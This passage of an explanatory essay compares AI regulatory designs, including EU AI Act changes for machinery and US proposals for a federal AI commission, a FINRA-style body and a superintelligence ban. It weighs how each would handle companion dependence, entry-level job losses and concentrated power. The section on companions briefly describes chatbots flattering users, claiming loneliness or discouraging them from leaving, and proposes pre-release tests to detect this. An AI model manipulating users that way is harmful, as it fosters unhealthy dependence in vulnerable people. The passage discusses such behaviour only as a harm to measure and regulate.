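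The Omnibus moved only machinery into this second group, so that manufacturers would not have to comply with two overlapping laws. The European Parliament had wanted to move all the products, according to Cuatrecasas. The Commission must now add equivalent AI requirements to machinery law, to apply by August 2028. By August 2027 it must also identify where other product laws already protect people as well as the AI Act does, so that it can relax the duplicate duties.

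In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object that this leaves workers' protection uncertain. They imagine a forklift truck whose AI should brake before a collision but fails to recognise a person and leaves no record of why. Manufacturers may use the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani point out that a standard cannot create a protection that the law does not guarantee.

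The delay is no longer than for other products, whose AI duties also start in August 2028, and ordinary machinery-safety law still applies. The greater risk is that the Commission will miss its deadline or write weaker rules. Ståhl and Romani also fear a narrower definition of a "safety component", the kind of part to which the high-risk duties apply. The Omnibus excludes AI that its supplier intends only for purposes such as convenience or user assistance, so intended use matters, as it does at the FDA. But the definition covers any part whose failure would endanger people, so a manufacturer could not exempt an emergency brake by calling it a convenience feature.

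### American laws and proposals

The United States has no general federal law on AI, and the White House has ruled out licensing. Its departing adviser Sriram Krishnan said in July, "There will not be an FDA for AI" (PYMNTS, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*, 2026). Weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House had reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. The government lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations.

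In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) describe these interventions as patches. Programmers call it "technical debt" when hasty fixes make later changes to their software harder. "Regulatory debt" builds up similarly when a government regulates new technology with laws meant for other purposes. Congress never passed suitable laws for data brokers, cloud computing, search engines or app stores, and AI companies now depend on all of them. Ramzanali and Lenhart want a new expert agency to cover these markets as well as AI.

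In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the lawyer Cass Sunstein (2026) proposes a commission of about five members, along the lines of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It would be able to investigate companies, require regular reports, make rules, impose penalties and issue emergency orders. Sunstein leaves open whether it should license models or whether AI companies should pay for it.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

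The most restrictive proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. According to the magazine Reason, it would outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

| Design | What it would control | Status in early December 2026 |
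|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Law, in force since January |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties | Law |
| Illinois audit law | Developers of advanced models hire independent auditors | Law, duties not yet in force |
| California's verification law | The state designates and oversees organisations that verify AI risks | Law, not yet operating |
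| Sunstein's commission | Reports, rules, penalties and emergency orders, perhaps licences | Proposal |
| Hassabis's FINRA-style body | Industry standards for advanced AI | Proposal |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Whether companies may develop the most advanced AI | Bill before Congress |
| Ramzanali and Lenhart's agency | Safety testing, transparency, competition and personal data | Proposal |

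The state laws on advanced AI are poorly suited to gradual harms. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A harm spread over millions of people and ten years would not count, however large the total.

### Dependence on AI companions

Testing before release could detect some causes of dependence. Evaluators could run long simulated conversations and count how often a model flatters the user, claims to be lonely or tries to stop the user from leaving. If a model did these things often, its developer could retrain it before anyone became attached to it.

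But a model can pass such a test and still do harm if using AI for work also makes people lonelier, as the ChatGPT experiment suggests. When someone asks a chatbot rather than a colleague for help with a spreadsheet, the chatbot isn't manipulating them, so a tester would find nothing wrong in the conversation. To detect the harm, researchers would have to follow users for months and compare them with people who used AI less.

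The EU could act against an app that exploited lonely teenagers, because the AI Act bans harmful manipulation and harmful exploitation of vulnerable people. Ordinary dependence on AI companions would be much harder to address under the Act's rules for models. People also grow attached to older and cheaper models, so the risk does not depend on the most advanced capabilities and probably lacks the first essential feature of a systemic risk.

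Sunstein's commission might do better. It could require companies to report how many people talk to a chatbot for more than, say, three hours a day, and then make rules about chatbot design. Congress would have to give the commission authority over everyday harms as well as catastrophic ones.

### The loss of entry-level work

A test can show that a model can do a junior accountant's tasks, but not whether firms will then hire fewer accountants, give them better work, or cut prices and expand. Researchers still disagree about how earlier models affected young people's employment, even with payroll records for millions of workers.

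The AI Act's high-risk rules cover software that decides which applicant gets a job, but not an employer's decision to stop advertising the job. The rules for models fit the loss of such jobs somewhat better than they fit loneliness, because a model's ability to replace junior staff often depends on how advanced it is. A developer could reasonably treat a large loss of work as a threat to economic security.

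Even so, each developer would assess only its own models. Suppose five developers each expect their model to remove 2% of entry-level jobs, and each regards anything below 3% as acceptable. If the losses do not overlap, 10% of the jobs disappear even though all five developers followed the procedure. This is the ten-sector problem again, with developers in place of sectors. A horizontal regulator avoids it only if someone sets a combined limit for all developers.

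The code also makes this harder by letting a developer do less work on a model that is similar to, or safer than, one it already considers safe. This makes sense for a danger like help with weapons, where a weaker model adds little to what an attacker can already do. But a second model may add to the harm to jobs simply because more firms use it.

It is also unclear what a regulator should do if it finds the harm. Withdrawing a useful model because it does junior work well would deprive everyone of it, including small firms that could never afford junior staff. Training subsidies and tax changes would be better tools, but legislatures control those. An AI regulator would probably help most by providing information. It could make developers publish how much of their business customers' use falls in each occupation, which would help labour ministries spot a decline early.

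The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would have the most direct effect on jobs. It could slow further losses by slowing AI, but it would also give up the benefits, and employers could keep replacing junior staff with the models they already had.

### The concentration of economic power

A model's test results do not show who will depend on it. Two equally capable models could have very different effects if one has a thousand customers and the other runs in most of a country's hospitals, banks and courts. Concentration depends on market shares, contracts and how easily customers can switch, which a regulator can measure only after release.

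Competition authorities already study these things, and can block mergers or stop a company from shutting out its rivals. The AI Office could restrict a dangerous model, but cannot break up a company for becoming too powerful. A developer that followed the code and recorded concentration of power as a risk would have to judge whether its own success was acceptable.

Ramzanali and Lenhart's agency is best suited to this harm because promoting competition would be one of its main duties. It would also cover neighbouring markets, which matters because a company that owns the cloud computers, the search engine and the app store can favour its own AI at each stage, even if its model is safe.

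Other designs could make concentration worse. A $20 million licence would be a minor expense for Google but could keep a start-up out of the market. Large companies would also have more influence over the rules of a self-regulatory body. A pause on advanced development would stop the leaders from pulling further ahead but might also protect them from new competitors.

| Design | AI companions | Entry-level work | Concentrated power |
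|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Can stop manipulative designs, probably not ordinary dependence | Developers may have to assess it; no power over hiring | Developers must consider it; remedies lie in competition law |
| State laws on advanced AI | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| Sunstein's commission | Could require usage reports and regulate design | Could measure the losses | Licensing might increase it |
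| FINRA-style body | Only if its standards cover dependence | Little effect | Large members might shape the rules |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Existing companions could remain in use | Could slow further losses | Might protect today's leaders |
| Ramzanali and Lenhart's agency | Could limit the personal data that companions exploit | No direct power | Could promote competition |

None of these designs makes a body responsible for the total of any of the three harms. A legislature could add that duty to most of them, but would have to do so explicitly.

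### Capture and shared mistakes

Critics fear that AI companies would *capture* a central regulator, so that it served them rather than the public. The regulator would depend on a handful of rich companies for information, and its staff could earn far more by joining them. Weak technical standards would also weaken the AI Act, which relies on them, and the Carnegie Endowment notes that industry has historically driven those standards.

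Sector regulators have the same problem, as the FAA's reliance on Boeing showed. But a medical regulator also hears from hospitals, doctors and insurers, who may complain about a bad product because they have to use it. A regulator that dealt only with developers would hear less from them. A government could reduce the danger by giving customers a formal right to complain, paying technical staff well, and funding the regulator through a fixed charge that companies cannot negotiate.

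A country can have both a central AI regulator and sector regulators, so it need not rely on a single regulator whose mistakes, Narayanan and Kapoor worry, would affect every industry. Suppose a central regulator and a hospital regulator each miss one dangerous model in ten. If they test independently, both miss only one in a hundred. If the hospital regulator accepts the central regulator's report instead of testing, one in ten still gets through. Sharing expertise saves money but can lead both regulators to miss the same models, so sector regulators should keep some ability to run their own tests.

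### Presidential control

The third objection, specific to the United States, is that a president could press an AI regulator to favour a friendly company or punish a critical one. For decades, Congress protected the heads of many agencies from dismissal without a good reason. President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, in 2025, and the Supreme Court ruled for him in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, concludes that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House.

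Sunstein wants a commission anyway, though he also thinks Congress probably lacks the power to make it independent. A president could publicly promise not to dismiss its members without good reason. Nobody could enforce the promise, but breaking it might be embarrassing.

The objection applies to sector regulators as well. The FDA and the EPA already answered to the president before the ruling, and the EPA has recently reversed its position on greenhouse gases. The president can also intervene in AI without an agency, as the interventions of June 2026 showed. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite two legal scholars who consider such "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary law. An agency would at least have to publish its rules and defend them in court. But gradual harms need steady attention for decades, and no statute can guarantee that from officials whom each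 new president can replace.

Gadinis would avoid the problem by limiting the government's direct role. An independent board would write safety standards for AI companies, and independent auditors would check compliance. The companies already have many of the procedures that the auditors would inspect. Microsoft, for example, has reviewed more than 1,900 sensitive uses of its technology since 2019 and once refused to supply real-time facial recognition for police body cameras. In Gadinis's view, the companies still lack independent confirmation that they follow their own procedures.

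The model is accounting, where professional bodies set up a committee in London in 1973 to write international standards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to recognise the standards until the committee became more independent. In 2001 a new board took over, with full-time members who had given up their ties to firms. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards.

The history also shows how much private standards depend on public power. The committee reformed because the SEC had something it wanted, and companies follow the standards because laws require them to. Ramzanali and Lenhart make the same point about FINRA, which enforces federal securities law under the SEC's supervision. Auditors can also fail, especially when the company they inspect pays them. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001, and Congress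 responded by creating a public body to oversee auditors.

Independent audits would be most useful for dangers that a company can control on its own premises, such as the theft of a model. An auditor can check whether a company tested its chatbot for manipulation and acted on the results. But an auditor who inspects one company at a time would not learn whether a country's graduates were struggling to find first jobs, or how many hospitals relied on the same model, unless the standard required companies to report those figures and somebody added them up.
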